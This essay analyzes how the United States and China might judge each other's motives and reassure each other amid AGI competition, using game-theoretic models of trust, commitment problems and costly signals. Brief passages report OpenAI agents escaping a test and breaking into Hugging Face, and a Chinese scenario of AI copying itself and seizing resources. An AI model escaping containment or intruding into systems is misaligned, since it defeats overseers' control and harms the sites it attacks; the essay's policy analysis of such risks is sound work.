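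Each kind of evidence has exceptions. A frightened state may occupy a weak neighbor as a buffer against a strong one, which is one explanation of Soviet control over Eastern Europe. A government may persecute a minority because it suspects them of working for a foreign enemy. Leaders may also recite an official ideology that they no longer believe. Even so, these signs should distinguish greedy states from security seekers better than most of those in the table of AI programs, because nearly every capable state has a reason to pursue AGI, but far fewer security seekers have a reason to bully a harmless neighbor.

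Kydd also thought that the motives of democracies are easier to judge, because they argue about policy in public and outsiders can see what the people who shape it want. Public debate helps less when an AGI program is secret. Outsiders could follow a debate about what the country should do with AGI and still not know what the few people in charge of the program had decided.

*The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, 2023) argues that a leader's domestic choices may influence their international reputation as much as past foreign policy does. It focuses on what those choices suggest about how the leader would behave in a future crisis, which depends on resolve as well as motives.

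In Kydd's reassurance game, very distrustful states face a narrow window for the size of a reassuring gesture, but domestic conduct can avoid this problem. Suppose trust is only 0.05 and the first step is a domestic reform, such as easing censorship. A security-seeking state whose leader wants a more open society gains 1 from the reform whatever the rival does, so it reforms even with almost no trust in its rival. A greedy state whose leader needs a tightly controlled society to support expansion loses 1 from the same reform. In return it would get only a 5% chance of gaining 2 later, which is worth 0.1, so it doesn't imitate the security seeker.

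The end of the Cold War fits this pattern. In December 1986, a year before the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. George Shultz later wrote that the release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest skeptics. Gorbachev also allowed more open public debate and loosened state control of the economy. He had domestic reasons for these reforms, and the West could do little to exploit the reforms. They may have helped Americans take his later military concessions seriously, but several things were changing at once, and their effects are hard to separate.

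This evidence is limited because domestic and foreign aims don't always go together. Some governments have been liberal at home while conquering colonies, and some dictators have been content with their borders. Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to be greedy or security-seeking. If 60% of security seekers and 30% of greedy states would carry out a given reform, seeing it lowers the probability of greed from 50% to about 33%, which is useful but far from proof. Observers can also mistake a state's being on their side for a lack of greed. After Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in 1961, his crackdown on communists reassured American officials. It was good evidence of which side he would take in the Cold War, but weak evidence of whether he would want to expand if he could.

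### What governments actually look at

Governments don't necessarily give the most weight to the signs that best distinguish greedy rivals from security-seeking ones. Yarhi-Milo found that British military planners in the 1930s judged German intentions largely by the pace of rearmament. In late 1937 they thought the German army was unlikely to consider itself ready for a land offensive before 1939 or 1940. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany wouldn't be prepared for war before January 1942. That November, the British military attaché in Berlin expected war in the autumn of 1939, which is when it came. Counting weapons could help estimate when Germany might fight, but it was much less useful for working out what Hitler wanted.

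Neville Chamberlain relied on Hitler's assurance that he wanted only to unite Germans in one state. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain told colleagues he was satisfied that Hitler "would not go back on his word." Some members of the cabinet put more weight on the promises Hitler had already broken. Those broken promises were better evidence, because a leader with unlimited aims had every reason to give Chamberlain the same assurance.

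Germany's takeover of Austria and the Sudetenland couldn't show whether Hitler wanted only to unite Germans or to dominate Europe, because either aim would have led him to take both. In March 1939 he occupied the Czech lands, which was likely only if he wanted to dominate Europe. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, pointed out that Germany had used its methods against non-Germans for the first time. Yarhi-Milo thinks the invasion changed Chamberlain's mind partly because it broke a personal promise and humiliated him, so he may have reached a sound conclusion partly for a weaker reason.

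Other leaders never changed their minds. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, still saw the Soviet Union as expansionist despite Gorbachev's concessions. Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, still saw it as merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan. Either man could have been right about Soviet motives, but someone who can explain any Soviet action equally well under both views cannot learn about those motives from what the Soviets do. Mueller expects the same difficulty with AI, warning in Kreps and colleagues that foreign audiences can almost always find words or actions that fit their existing suspicions, so American restraint might not change many minds.

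Yarhi-Milo found that American intelligence analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict which weapons the Soviets would build, then used the predicted weapons as evidence of those intentions. The same could easily happen with AGI. Analysts who assume that a rival wants dominance might predict a huge expansion of its data centers, and officials might then cite the prediction as evidence that the rival wants dominance.

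Before a government offers inspection to a rival, each of its analysts could write down how likely a security seeker and a greedy state would be to accept, and why. Analysts could still disagree about the rival's motives, but they would find it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome reply afterward. If most expected both types to refuse, the government could redesign the offer before making it.

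## What does the record show about the American and Chinese efforts?

Private companies build most of the advanced AI in both the United States and China, and neither government is publicly known to run a single AGI program. Outsiders therefore have to judge the two countries' motives from economic plans, export rules, military decisions, speeches and remarks by company founders. Either a greedy or a security-seeking motive could explain nearly all of this evidence, and it helps only where one type of state would be more likely to produce it.

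### What each country is aiming for

China's main AI policy, "AI Plus," is a plan to spread AI through the economy, government, research and daily life. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes it as an umbrella strategy rather than a funding program, so it has no single budget that foreign analysts could watch for a sudden push toward AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), thinks China's leaders care about AI more than any other technology but see it as something that will help a huge number of industries, while Americans tend to ask of each new result whether AGI is close.

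AI is already widely used in China. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), from the finance site 金融界, excerpts a September 2026 essay by State Security Minister Chen Yixin. According to the essay, more than 500 million people used AI products by June, and daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is up to 280,000 tokens a day per user, far more than most people could read, so businesses and automated software probably account for much of it.

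A security seeker would want AI Plus for the growth it could bring, and so would a greedy state, since a richer country with better factories can build stronger armed forces. The plan is therefore weak evidence about whether China is greedy. It is better evidence that China has not staked everything on reaching superintelligence first, because a government that had would probably have written a different plan.

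Some Chinese writing is more ambitious. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article for a Communist Party theory magazine, calls AI a tool of production rather than a new kind of mind. But Yang also complains that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, and wants the country to move from following to leading. Yang expects this to be easier under China's "whole-nation system," which lets the state concentrate resources on chosen fields. A country under foreign chip restrictions has defensive reasons to want its own supply of chips, but a country planning to seize territory would want one too, because its enemies could otherwise cut off its chips when the war began.

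Several Chinese firms say openly that they want AGI. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared devoted to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has the same goal, and that other firms talk to investors about recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). Chorzempa calls himself an outlier in taking these ambitions so seriously. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that a third developer, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training."

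These firms may not mean the same thing by AGI as their American competitors do. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to develop slowly, through robots learning from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine software rapidly improving itself. Qian suspects that each country favors the route that suits its strengths, since China is strong in robotics and the United States has more chips. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

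American officials talk about AI as a contest with a winner much more than Chinese officials do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States leads China and will keep leading. It also cites the congressional commission that proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in 2024, and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, who has written in favor of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals."

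A government would talk this way whether it wanted to dominate others or was afraid. Sheehan recalls Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warning that if China reached superintelligence first, it could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this, and says that specialists in nuclear security find it very hard to accept. But if Bessent believes it, he has a defensive reason to want to win. By the same reasoning, an American victory would leave China subservient, so a Chinese official who believed Bessent would have good reason to be afraid even if American motives were entirely defensive.

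### Chips and open models

The United States restricts the AI chips that China can buy. AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under license in November 2026 was the H200, from the second tier of Nvidia's range. That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

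Bessent argues that keeping the American lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer systems. That is a security seeker's reason, and a valid one if Chinese models do help attackers. Chen's essay gives the greedy reading. One of the six dangers he lists is monopoly, by which he means certain countries using blacklists, technology controls and closed products to hold others back in the name of national security. Chip controls can serve either purpose. A narrow ban on chips for military use would be easier to explain as self-defense than a broad one that also slows hospitals and factories, but a frightened government might still choose the broad ban because chips are so easy to move from civilian to military use.

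China is well behind the United States in computing power. Thompson describes it as significantly behind in both chips and data centers. Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, an effort he thought was probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying that the controls work, but Yang's complaint about training chips, which comes from the Chinese side, also suggests that China is behind.

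The gap in advanced chips makes China's apparent restraint harder to interpret. If China had as many of these chips as the United States and still put most of its effort into everyday uses, that would be good evidence that its leaders were not trying to reach superintelligence first. But a Chinese government that badly wanted to win that race might also concentrate on everyday uses, because it does not yet have enough chips to compete.

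Chinese developers have released many of their models openly, and argue that this lets security teams inspect and modify the models and use them for defense. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes one such use. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face then investigated using GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

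Releasing models openly suits Chinese developers commercially because they are behind, and keeping the best models closed suits American firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI because they are ahead. Closed models are also harder for criminals to misuse. Companies in both countries made most of these choices for themselves. So although open release looks generous and closed models can look like hoarding, an observer should not treat either practice as proof of a country's good or bad intentions.

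### Military and intelligence uses

Chen writes that AI is fundamentally changing war. He says whichever side can use algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield, and cites the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel as an example. But the same month, China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, Sun Lei, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

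The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and it rejected limits on its use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In October 2026, Trump announced a government task force called the "Super Intelligence Force."

| Fact | Security-seeking reading | Greedy reading |
|---|---|---|
| US plans an Autonomous Warfare Command | It needs to keep up with rivals' drones | It wants to use force abroad with fewer American casualties |
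| Pentagon refuses limits on Claude | No supplier should be able to restrict its forces in a crisis | It wants to use AI in ways that even the supplier thinks are wrong |
| US creates the Super Intelligence Force | Several agencies need to prepare for the same dangers | The state wants to direct AI toward national dominance |
| Chen calls AI decisive in battle | China has watched American forces use it and feels exposed | China wants the same advantage, perhaps against Taiwan |
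| Sun urges caution with military AI | China fears an arms race | China wants to slow the leader while it catches up |

None of these facts favors either reading by much. Armed forces prepare for wars they hope to avoid, and few would let a contractor decide what they may do with equipment they bought. The Pentagon's refusal would be more revealing if the limits had ruled out only actions that no defender would need.

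The list is also biased. Anthropic could argue with the Pentagon in public, so foreigners learned about the disagreement. If a Chinese company objected to how the People's Liberation Army used its model, outsiders would probably never hear of it. An observer who only counted alarming facts would therefore tend to judge the more open country more harshly. The absence of a similar Chinese quarrel is almost no evidence that Chinese forces accept limits.

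Chen's essay is better evidence of fear than of greed. He cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attackers could soon find software flaws and break into systems automatically, which he considers a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China. Chen also accused foreign spies of using AI to collect secrets, and blamed careless Chinese users for entering sensitive data into foreign products.

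Most of this is what one would expect from any country's security minister, and he has a professional interest in making threats sound serious. He put political security first on his list, warning that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumors and stir up conflict inside China. A ruling party that fears for its own survival may see foreign threats where a more secure government would not. Other states may find such a party hard to reassure even if it has no wish to expand, because it also fears the openness that would reassure them.

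The essay also does not rule out greed. Chen urged China both to seize the initiative in AI and to guard against its risks. In Glaser's typology, that advice would fit an insecure greedy state and a frightened security seeker equally well.

### Warnings about losing control

Both countries also worry about AI that no one controls. In September 2024, a framework published under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, included a scenario in which future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself and competes with people for control. A 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario. In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to get better at detecting and stopping improper behavior. In July, Xi said that AI should "always remain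 under human control."

Days before Xi met Trump in November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published an article about an "intelligence explosion," in which AI improves very rapidly. According to jacquesthibs, it warned that such AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language yet on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the key phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence.

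The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke, points out that Chen's essay two months earlier didn't mention human extinction at all, and that China had just dismissed the American debate about it as "fearmongering." The *Qiushi* article's different emphasis could mean that official thinking changed during the autumn, or equally that a spy chief and a theory journal focus on different risks.

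In the United States, the most prominent warnings have come from companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier" and won rare agreement from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have paused some of their own work. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Trump has been less receptive and resisted curbs when Xi raised safeguards at the White House in September.

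Warnings about losing control of AI show that a government or company is prudent, but they are weak evidence of peaceful motives, since a state that planned to conquer its neighbors would also want its AI to obey. The warnings are still useful, because even rivals that completely distrust each other can share an interest in avoiding an accident.

A pause by a leading company is better evidence of its priorities than a warning, because the company gives up time by pausing. But the pause doesn't show the U.S. government's priorities unless the government was involved.

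These American gestures have not reassured Chinese commentators. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's call to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic. That reading is understandable from Beijing's position, since a slowdown that everyone accepted would preserve the American lead. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) took the Hugging Face break-in as proof that the American approach leaves too much to the market and gives too little attention to safety. Zhong also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own safety above everyone else's, language that Chinese officials often use to criticize American export controls.

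Chinese critics see both the American government's controls and American companies' calls for restraint as attempts to hold China down, and they see American lack of restraint as reckless. American officials can judge China with similar suspicion, treating its safety rules as propaganda and its open models as a bid for influence.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in November

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to start talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for discussing incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence." They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the two governments' accounts of that meeting agree only in part.

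| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Remarks by Trump and Bessent the next day | Official report by the state news agency Xinhua |
| Controlling AI | The two sides will create "joint guardrails" | Xi called for more coordination on security risks, and for AI to stay under human control |
| Military AI | Both agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation | Not mentioned |
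| Wider cooperation | American labs should keep their lead | Trump proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence" |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged human control, but not that he and Trump agreed on it. Bessent's account could still be right, since official reports of such meetings are short and leave things out, and Xi's remarks are compatible with it. But a foreign government should be more confident that the leaders discussed the subject than that China has accepted a particular rule.

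The rule is vague. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent spoke of "major" operations, which leaves unclear which ones count. A person who takes only seconds to approve each target a machine suggests is also "involved." Both a greedy state and a security seeker could accept such a promise, because neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake and neither would have to give anything up.

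Events around the meeting also limited how reassuring it could be. The new chip restrictions came out three days earlier. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and he may be right that the two can coexist, as arms control and superpower rivalry did during the Cold War. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) nevertheless expected the chip curbs to test the improved relations.

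The talks are more valuable for what they could lead to. If each government used the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident of its own, it would give its rival information it might have preferred to hide. That would be somewhat better evidence of good faith than a promise nobody can check.

### Is there a race to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that talk of a race between the United States and China goes beyond the evidence. Much of what is publicly known about China supports him. Its largest AI policy promotes wide use of AI, and its leaders have not organized their strategy around AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who cite his work, agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." They also warn that acting as if there were a race could create one, because a country that hears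 its rival is racing has a reason to start.

The best case against Ó hÉigeartaigh begins with the companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot say they want AGI, and Chorzempa describes Chinese laboratories as "fast followers" that expect to rely on American work on alignment and security. Even without a national plan, a follower can let the leader fund the discoveries, copy what works and speed up when the gap is small.

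The chip shortage strengthens this case, since China may not yet have enough chips to race. Its government could also change course quickly. In *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* (2026), Fang Shimin, a Chinese science writer critical of the government, describes a country feverish about overtaking the United States. He quotes a deputy dean at Peking University who predicted that China would certainly win within three to five years, partly because of the whole-nation system and central leadership, a prediction Fang finds ridiculous. He also thinks China would never allow a public debate about slowing down like the one in the United States, so outsiders would probably see little dissent even if many Chinese experts had doubts.

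Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the stronger case about what China's government has done so far. But his critics make a good point that this record guarantees little, because a state that can direct its firms might turn a dozen commercial AGI projects into a national one within months. The evidence justifies watching for signs of a Chinese sprint, such as the government suddenly gathering scarce chips from several companies into one place, but not an American policy that treats a sprint as a fact.

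Two security seekers can race out of fear, so whether there is a race is also a separate question from whether either side is greedy. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics were entirely right, an observer would learn more about China's urgency but little more about its aims.

### Can a country of rival firms have one motive?

Glaser and Kydd treat each state as a single decision-maker, which fits the United States and China poorly. American policy on AI comes from a president who wants to win, a Treasury secretary who has openly disagreed with the commerce secretary over chips, a Pentagon in a dispute with one of its suppliers, and companies that compete with one another while asking everyone to slow down. China has a security ministry worried about political stability, an internet regulator worried about runaway AI, planners who want better factories, and founders who want AGI.

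Foreign analysts often miss these divisions. Xiao found in 2025 that Chinese officials and military researchers treated the work of Google DeepMind, a commercial laboratory, as an expression of state power. A breakthrough that the company made for scientific or commercial reasons could therefore look to them like a move by Washington. In Kydd's model, they would be updating their view of the American government based on a company's actions.

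The mistake is partly reasonable. China's government can call on its firms when it needs to, so Chinese officials may expect other countries to work the same way. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports that expectation. The company and the state wanted different things, but the state insisted that the company's limits would not bind it. A Chinese planner could fairly conclude that American firms' models would be available to American forces in a war, whatever the firms intend.

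For most purposes, then, the motives that matter are those of the people who could give orders to the program once it succeeded. In China that probably means Xi and a few others around him, whatever Liang hopes to build. In the United States it is less clear who those people would be. The president could claim emergency powers, but a company might reach AGI before anyone in government understood what it had. A rival would then need to know the intentions of a handful of executives as well, and theories of how states behave are little help with that.

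A divided country can also race without any national motive. Each company may speed up because it fears losing customers to domestic competitors, and a foreign government that sees only their combined effort will conclude that the country itself is trying to race. Chinese leaders could make the opposite mistake if they took Amodei's calls for restraint as a sign that Washington was about to slow down, since he can't commit the government to doing so.

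Internal division also matters because, as Glaser pointed out, pressure from abroad can decide which faction wins. American chip controls give Chinese writers like Yang a strong argument for self-reliance, while American hawks can cite Chinese talk of overtaking the United States as a strong reason for more controls.

### How far an impartial observer should move

Most of the evidence about the United States reflects one belief, that AI is a contest someone will win. The slogans, chip controls and military plans largely follow from that belief, so an observer should count them as roughly one piece of evidence rather than three. Suppose that 75% of greedy states in America's position would have behaved this way, and 60% of security-seeking states. The evidence then multiplies the odds that the United States is greedy by 1.25. For China, suppose that 50% of greedy states would have put wide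 use first while warning about loss of control, and 60% of security-seeking states. That multiplies the odds that China is greedy by about 0.83.

| Probability of greed before looking | United States after | China after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The percentages are guesses, and modest changes would erase the difference between the two countries. If a greedy China short of chips would have been just as likely as a peaceful one to focus on everyday uses, the Chinese figures shouldn't change. If nearly every frightened democracy with a lead would try to keep it, the American figures shouldn't change either. We also tend to see more of America's quarrels than China's, which is another reason not to make much of the gap.

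An observer's prior beliefs matter far more than this evidence. Someone who already thought China was probably greedy, because of its claims to Taiwan or its treatment of dissent, should still think so after reading everything its officials have published about AI. Someone who already distrusted the United States because of its wars abroad would find little reason in the record to stop. A government that threatened to sabotage either country's AI work based on this evidence would mostly be acting on what it already believed.

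## Can reassurance survive a large shift in power?

Even if the United States and China each knew exactly what the other wanted, that might not keep the peace if one of them expected to become far stronger through AGI. The other would also need to know how that country would act once it had that strength.

### Why a rising state's promise may be worthless

Many formal models explain war as a result of missing information. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so if each knew how strong and determined the other was, they could agree on a division that left both better off than fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that this explanation gives an odd reading of some wars. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted, and fought after it had learned more. A few days before the war began, Lord Halifax wrote to Chamberlain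 that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

Powell showed how two states can fight even when each fully understands the other. Suppose they are dividing territory that yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning today, so war is worth 48 a year to it. Next year the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 40% to 80%. From then on it could get 64 a year by fighting, so it will accept nothing less, which leaves 36 for its rival. The declining state expects this and attacks now because 48 a year is better than 36.

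Both states would do better with a deal than with a war. A war today is worth only 32 a year to the rising state, so it would gladly promise to split the territory evenly forever. But once it is stronger, it will have a reason to break that promise, and no court can enforce it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, notes that both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war but know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

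If *d* is the share of the value that war destroys, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present, war follows when

(increase in the rising state's chance of winning) × (1 − *d*) > *d*

With *d* at 0.2, the increase must exceed 25 percentage points. If the rising state's chance rose only from 40% to 60%, it would demand 48 and its rival would keep 52, so there would be no reason to fight.

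The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose each state values next year at 90% of this year. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps to 80% next year, it can credibly offer the declining state at most everything this year and 36 a year afterward. That offer is worth 424 in total, less than the 480 the declining state expects from war. If the rising state's chance instead grows by ten points a year for four years, it can offer everything for four years before it demands 64 a year. That offer is worth about 580, so the declining state accepts.

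Powell found that an advantage to striking first can cause war in the same way. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power in the rival's favor.

The rising state in this example takes whatever its strength allows. If it were certain to stay content with its present share, and its rival knew this, it would keep the promise and the problem would disappear. So a security seeker could escape Powell's trap only by convincing its rival that it would remain one after becoming much stronger.

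### What a dominant state would have to prove

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, a lasting lead over all of them. Rivals might fear that it would use the advantage to end their existence as independent states, which Patell and Guest call "trampling." They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a government that believed in it might attack early and even accept some risk of nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States might race for superintelligence because it believes superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that the same belief implies the race could cause a war between great powers.

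Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to reassurance. The *power shift problem* is that American behavior today, while other states can still resist, is poor evidence of how the United States would behave when they couldn't. Penalties that seem large now might also seem trivial to a state with that much power. The *type shift problem* is Jervis's worry that motives can change, which a large gain in power makes worse because leaders may want more once they can get it. No government has ever held an advantage this large, so there is no precedent to judge by.

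Their appendix models this as a game. A leading state, which is either restrained or aggressive, chooses how costly a signal to send. Its rival sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

To illustrate how the signals work, suppose a preventive war gives each side a payoff of −20. If there is no war and the leader dominates the rival, the rival gets −100, while the leader gets 100 if it is aggressive and 0 if it is restrained. If there is no war and the leader holds back, both get 0.

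### Four ways to back up a promise

Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When the leader pays | What an aggressive leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Pays, then dominates |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Pays, and dominates anyway |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Holds back if the penalty is at least 100 |
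| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it shows restraint | Holds back if the deposit is at least 100 |

Money already spent on research into keeping AI within agreed limits would be a sunk cost. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war saves it 20 and lets it collect the 100 from domination later. It would therefore pay any sunk cost that a restrained leader would pay, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. A cost above 120 would deter the aggressive leader, but any cost above 20 would already deter the restrained one.

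Installment costs fail for the same reason. Quek's example is the upkeep of a military base abroad, which a state has to pay for year after year. An aggressive leader would treat these payments as part of the price of domination.

Tying hands means making a promise with a penalty for breaking it. If the penalty is 100 or more, even an aggressive leader keeps its word. Both types then make and keep the promise, so the rival never learns which type it faces and doesn't need to.

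A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments punish a broken promise mainly by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still have some downside, since ruling the world as a tyrant could be less attractive than outgrowing everyone else, but they doubt it would be enough.

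A promise could reveal a leader's type only in the rather strange case where an aggressive leader feared war no more than it feared leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up. In the example, leaving the advantage unused would have to count as a loss of at least 20, and the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 120. The aggressive leader would then refuse to promise anything and accept a war now.

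With a reducible cost, the leader gives up something valuable at the start and gets it back by showing restraint. Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and keeps or destroys them if the United States attacks. Like the penalty for breaking a promise, the deposit has to be worth at least as much as domination, but unlike that penalty, it doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments being angry.

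Escrow has practical difficulties. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait for that date and then attack. One answer is to keep many AI chips in another country indefinitely while Americans use them remotely. Economic growth could also make the deposit too small. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a deposit worth a tenth of national income today would be worth only a hundredth of it. A dominant United States might also take the assets back by force, though it would have to do so while attacking its rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

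### A larger prize calls for a riskier gesture

Kydd's reassurance game gives more reason for hope because a greedy state loses more from the early gesture, on average, than a security seeker does, whereas both lose the same amount from a sunk cost. But even Kydd's result weakens as the later prize grows.

With trust at one third, a gesture in his game separated the types if the first-round stakes were between 0.67 and 2. That range was calculated with a payoff of 2 for exploiting a trusting rival in the second round. If AGI makes exploitation more valuable, a greedy state will accept a larger early loss to get the chance. The most a security seeker will risk stays the same, because it depends on what cooperation is worth.

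| Value of exploiting a trusting rival later | Smallest stakes a greedy state won't copy | Largest stakes a security seeker will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 20 | 6.67 | 2 |

Once exploitation is worth more than 6, no gesture can distinguish greedy rivals from security-seeking ones. Kydd's conclusion that security seekers can always reassure each other therefore holds only if conquest isn't worth far more than cooperation.

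AGI might also make peaceful cooperation more valuable, for example through faster growth and better medicine. If cooperation and exploitation both became ten times as valuable, the window would run from 6.7 to 20. A suitable gesture would exist, but the first step would be ten times as risky. States whose prior trust was one half or more would be in a better position, because their window has no upper limit.

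### Giving up the ability to dominate

Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, steps that would leave the United States unable to trample its rivals. Developers could build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or they could build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them against other countries, even if its operator orders it to.

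If rivals believed a guarantee, it would solve both the power shift and the type shift problems, because a stronger or more aggressive government still couldn't act on its wishes. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably. A system with no weapons skills might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, and a system that respected the limits might help build a successor that didn't. Making each system pass the limits on to the next would be harder still. It could also be dangerous, since developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

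To verify the guarantee, rivals would then need to know that every powerful American system had the limits and that there were no secret systems without them. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. The United States would therefore have to show that nobody had altered a model since inspectors last checked it. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might need to track large amounts of computing power across the country.

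The same guarantee could apply to weapons. An *active shield* is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner would have a reason to fake an attack to unlock it, and rivals would have a reason to hide a real one. A missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace would be easier to trust, because it only has to determine its location. Either kind of limit would have to cover much of the American arsenal, or rivals would worry about the weapons it left unrestricted.

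Patell and Guest think the United States could start soon on more modest measures. These include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. Laws that give Congress this control would need careful drafting. A 2014 war powers bill counted a combat operation as a significant armed conflict only if it involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI-controlled weapons might involve no members of the armed forces and be over within a week. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could lead rivals to think such weapons are on the way.

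### Why nuclear weapons may limit the shift

All these difficulties are worst if AGI could let one state dominate the others. James Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI probably couldn't let a state dominate a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons, because the rival could destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and an AGI-driven economic boom in the United States wouldn't change that.

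To escape retaliation, the leading state would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop them all from reaching their targets. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time, and thousands of steps would have to work the first time without a realistic test. If the rival has 100 weapons and AGI gives the attacker an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

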